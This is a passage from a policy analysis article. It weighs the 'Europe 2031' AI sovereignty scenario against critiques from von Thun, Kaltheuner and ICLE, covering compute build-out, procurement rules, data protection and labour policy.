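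Both took years, as did the dispute over Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and messages. Slack, a competitor, complained in July 2020 that Microsoft was bundling Teams with Office, and the Commission accepted binding promises from Microsoft in September 2025. Europe 2031 covers about the same length of time, so competition cases can help in the 2030s but are unlikely to prevent a shortage in 2029. Von Thun still has a point when he criticises Europe 2031 for never mentioning competition law or the DMA, because a country that expects to depend on a supplier has all the more reason to start early.

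### The authors' reply

Maximilian Negele, a co-author of Europe 2031, accepted much of this in a discussion with Kaltheuner on Jahangir's podcast. He agreed that the scenario is a bet on assumptions, that AI's development is not inevitable and that Europe should plan for several futures. He was open to more active market policy and did not think it conflicted with the scenario's recommendations.

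His main defence was that Europe needs computing power in any case. Even if models become commodities, the number of chips a country has will still determine how much work it can do with them. This is a good answer to the objection that the build-out only makes sense if the frontier matters. But if models were commodities, Europe could choose any of them, which weakens the case for demanding guaranteed access in return for the build-out. Kaltheuner replied that profits in such a market would go to the owners of the computing infrastructure, which the plan would leave under American ownership.

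The two also disagreed about money. Negele denied that the authors want to spend public funds or pensions on data centres. Negele said they want Europe to attract more of the private capital that is going into data centres anyway, and want pension funds to invest more in young companies generally. This fits poorly with the scenario's published recommendation, which calls for "public and private capital" on a scale without precedent in peacetime.

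Asked which parts of the AI supply chain Europe should concentrate on, Negele declined to choose. He said nobody in the United States had ever made such a choice, and that European governments should make it easier to raise capital, hire talent and grow across borders. For example, he favours a single optional form of company law for the whole EU. These reforms would help however the AI market develops. But his account of American history leaves out a lot of government support. The European Commission describes a long tradition of American support for the cloud industry through policy and large public contracts, and more recently federal backing for exports that combine American chips, cloud services and AI.

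Daan Juijn, another co-author, is more pessimistic about Europe's chances at the frontier than Kaltheuner or von Thun. He told Science|Business that Europe should support ambitious research on new kinds of AI but assume "by default" that it has lost the competition over today's large language models. Von Thun answers that few people in 1945 would have expected Germany and Japan to lead the world in cars and electronics. Both countries needed decades to do so, so Juijn could still be right about the next five years.

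### When buying European backfires

In the scenario, a fictional sovereignty regulation leaves the hospitals that bought European products most exposed to ransomware, which is an argument against using public demand. ICLE cites this episode as an example of how the real Act is likely to fail. When no European company can supply what the law reserves for European suppliers, companies have their engineers work on meeting the legal criteria instead of improving the product.

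The real Act, unlike the fictional one, would let a hospital keep an American service if no adequate alternative existed, and its strictest levels would apply to a small share of uses. It also contains little about which AI model a security team may use to look for flaws. The warning is more relevant to a future version with fewer exceptions. Kaltheuner does not want to force anyone to use inferior technology either. A government still has to decide how much worse a European product may be before it counts as inadequate, and somebody should test products against that standard before the contract and again every year.

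ICLE also argues that European ownership would not deliver the promised protection. A court in Ontario ordered the French company OVH to hand over customer data stored partly in France, because OVH did business in Canada. OVH is appealing. Foreign governments can also impose sanctions on a European provider or block its supply of chips. ICLE would protect data with encryption keys that only the customer holds, and guard against cut-offs with migration plans and the ability to run on several clouds. These safeguards would apply to both European and American providers.

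This argument is persuasive for stored data, since a provider cannot hand over what it cannot read. ICLE acknowledges that data is harder to protect while an AI model is processing it, because the machine has to decrypt it first. European ownership would also help guard against one important possibility, that an American parent company orders its European subsidiary to stop a service. ICLE considers this a small part of the risk, but European governments may well disagree after June 2026.

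ICLE expects the Act to leave European users with fewer choices and weaker tools. In its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the European Commission expects the benefits to exceed the costs, many of which arise only once, but it puts no figure on either. It counts on savings from joint purchases, shared computers and open-source software. ICLE's papers contain no estimate for the whole Act either. ICLE receives money from companies on various sides of the issues it studies, and the Commission is defending its own proposal, so an independent estimate would be useful.

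ICLE agrees with Europe 2031 that the remedy is to build tens of gigawatts of computing power in Europe. ICLE considers the Act too weak on construction. The promised 12-month limit on permits excludes the grid connection, which takes three to ten years.

### Facts and values

Market evidence will settle some of these disputes. By 2028 it should be clear whether customers still pay several times more for the best model, whether developers earn enough to cover their investment, and whether companies that bought AI agents produce more with them. Governments could decide now what they would do in each case. For example, if margins fell and open models kept up, governments could shift money from access guarantees to computing power of their own.

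Other disagreements would remain even if everybody agreed on the forecast. Europe 2031 recommends making dismissals easier and supporting people while they retrain. Denmark offers some evidence on how many jobs this would save or eliminate, but who should bear the risk is not a factual question. Von Thun objects that under this model companies can treat job losses as a given while the state pays for the consequences. He also resents the story's mockery of Europeans who use the time AI saves them for long lunches and family. Someone who worries about the public finances would see those lunches as lost output, but they may be the main benefit of AI for the people eating them.

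The economist Daron Acemoglu and others argue that political choices and trade unions influence whether a technology replaces workers or helps them. If they are right, labour protection could change which AI products companies develop, rather than only delay the replacement of workers.

The two camps disagree most about democratic consent. Kaltheuner fears "a permanent state of exception", in which governments cite the urgency of AI to justify special economic zones, faster permits and weaker labour law before voters have agreed to any of them. If the bet failed, people would trust their governments even less. Negele answers that politicians have avoided explaining hard choices to voters, and compares data centres with the railways, which many people also disliked at first. He says he shares her worry about a few technology owners ruling over everyone else, and that the authors left the subject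 out to keep the story focused on sovereignty.

Part of this disagreement comes from different beliefs about timing. Someone who expects rationing in 2029 will think there is no time for a two-year public debate, while someone who expects AI to spread over decades will see no reason to skip it. But Kaltheuner would object to governing by emergency even if she expected rationing in 2029. She also argues that if Europe is prepared to act on a wartime scale, it could instead direct that effort at reducing its dependence on American cloud companies.
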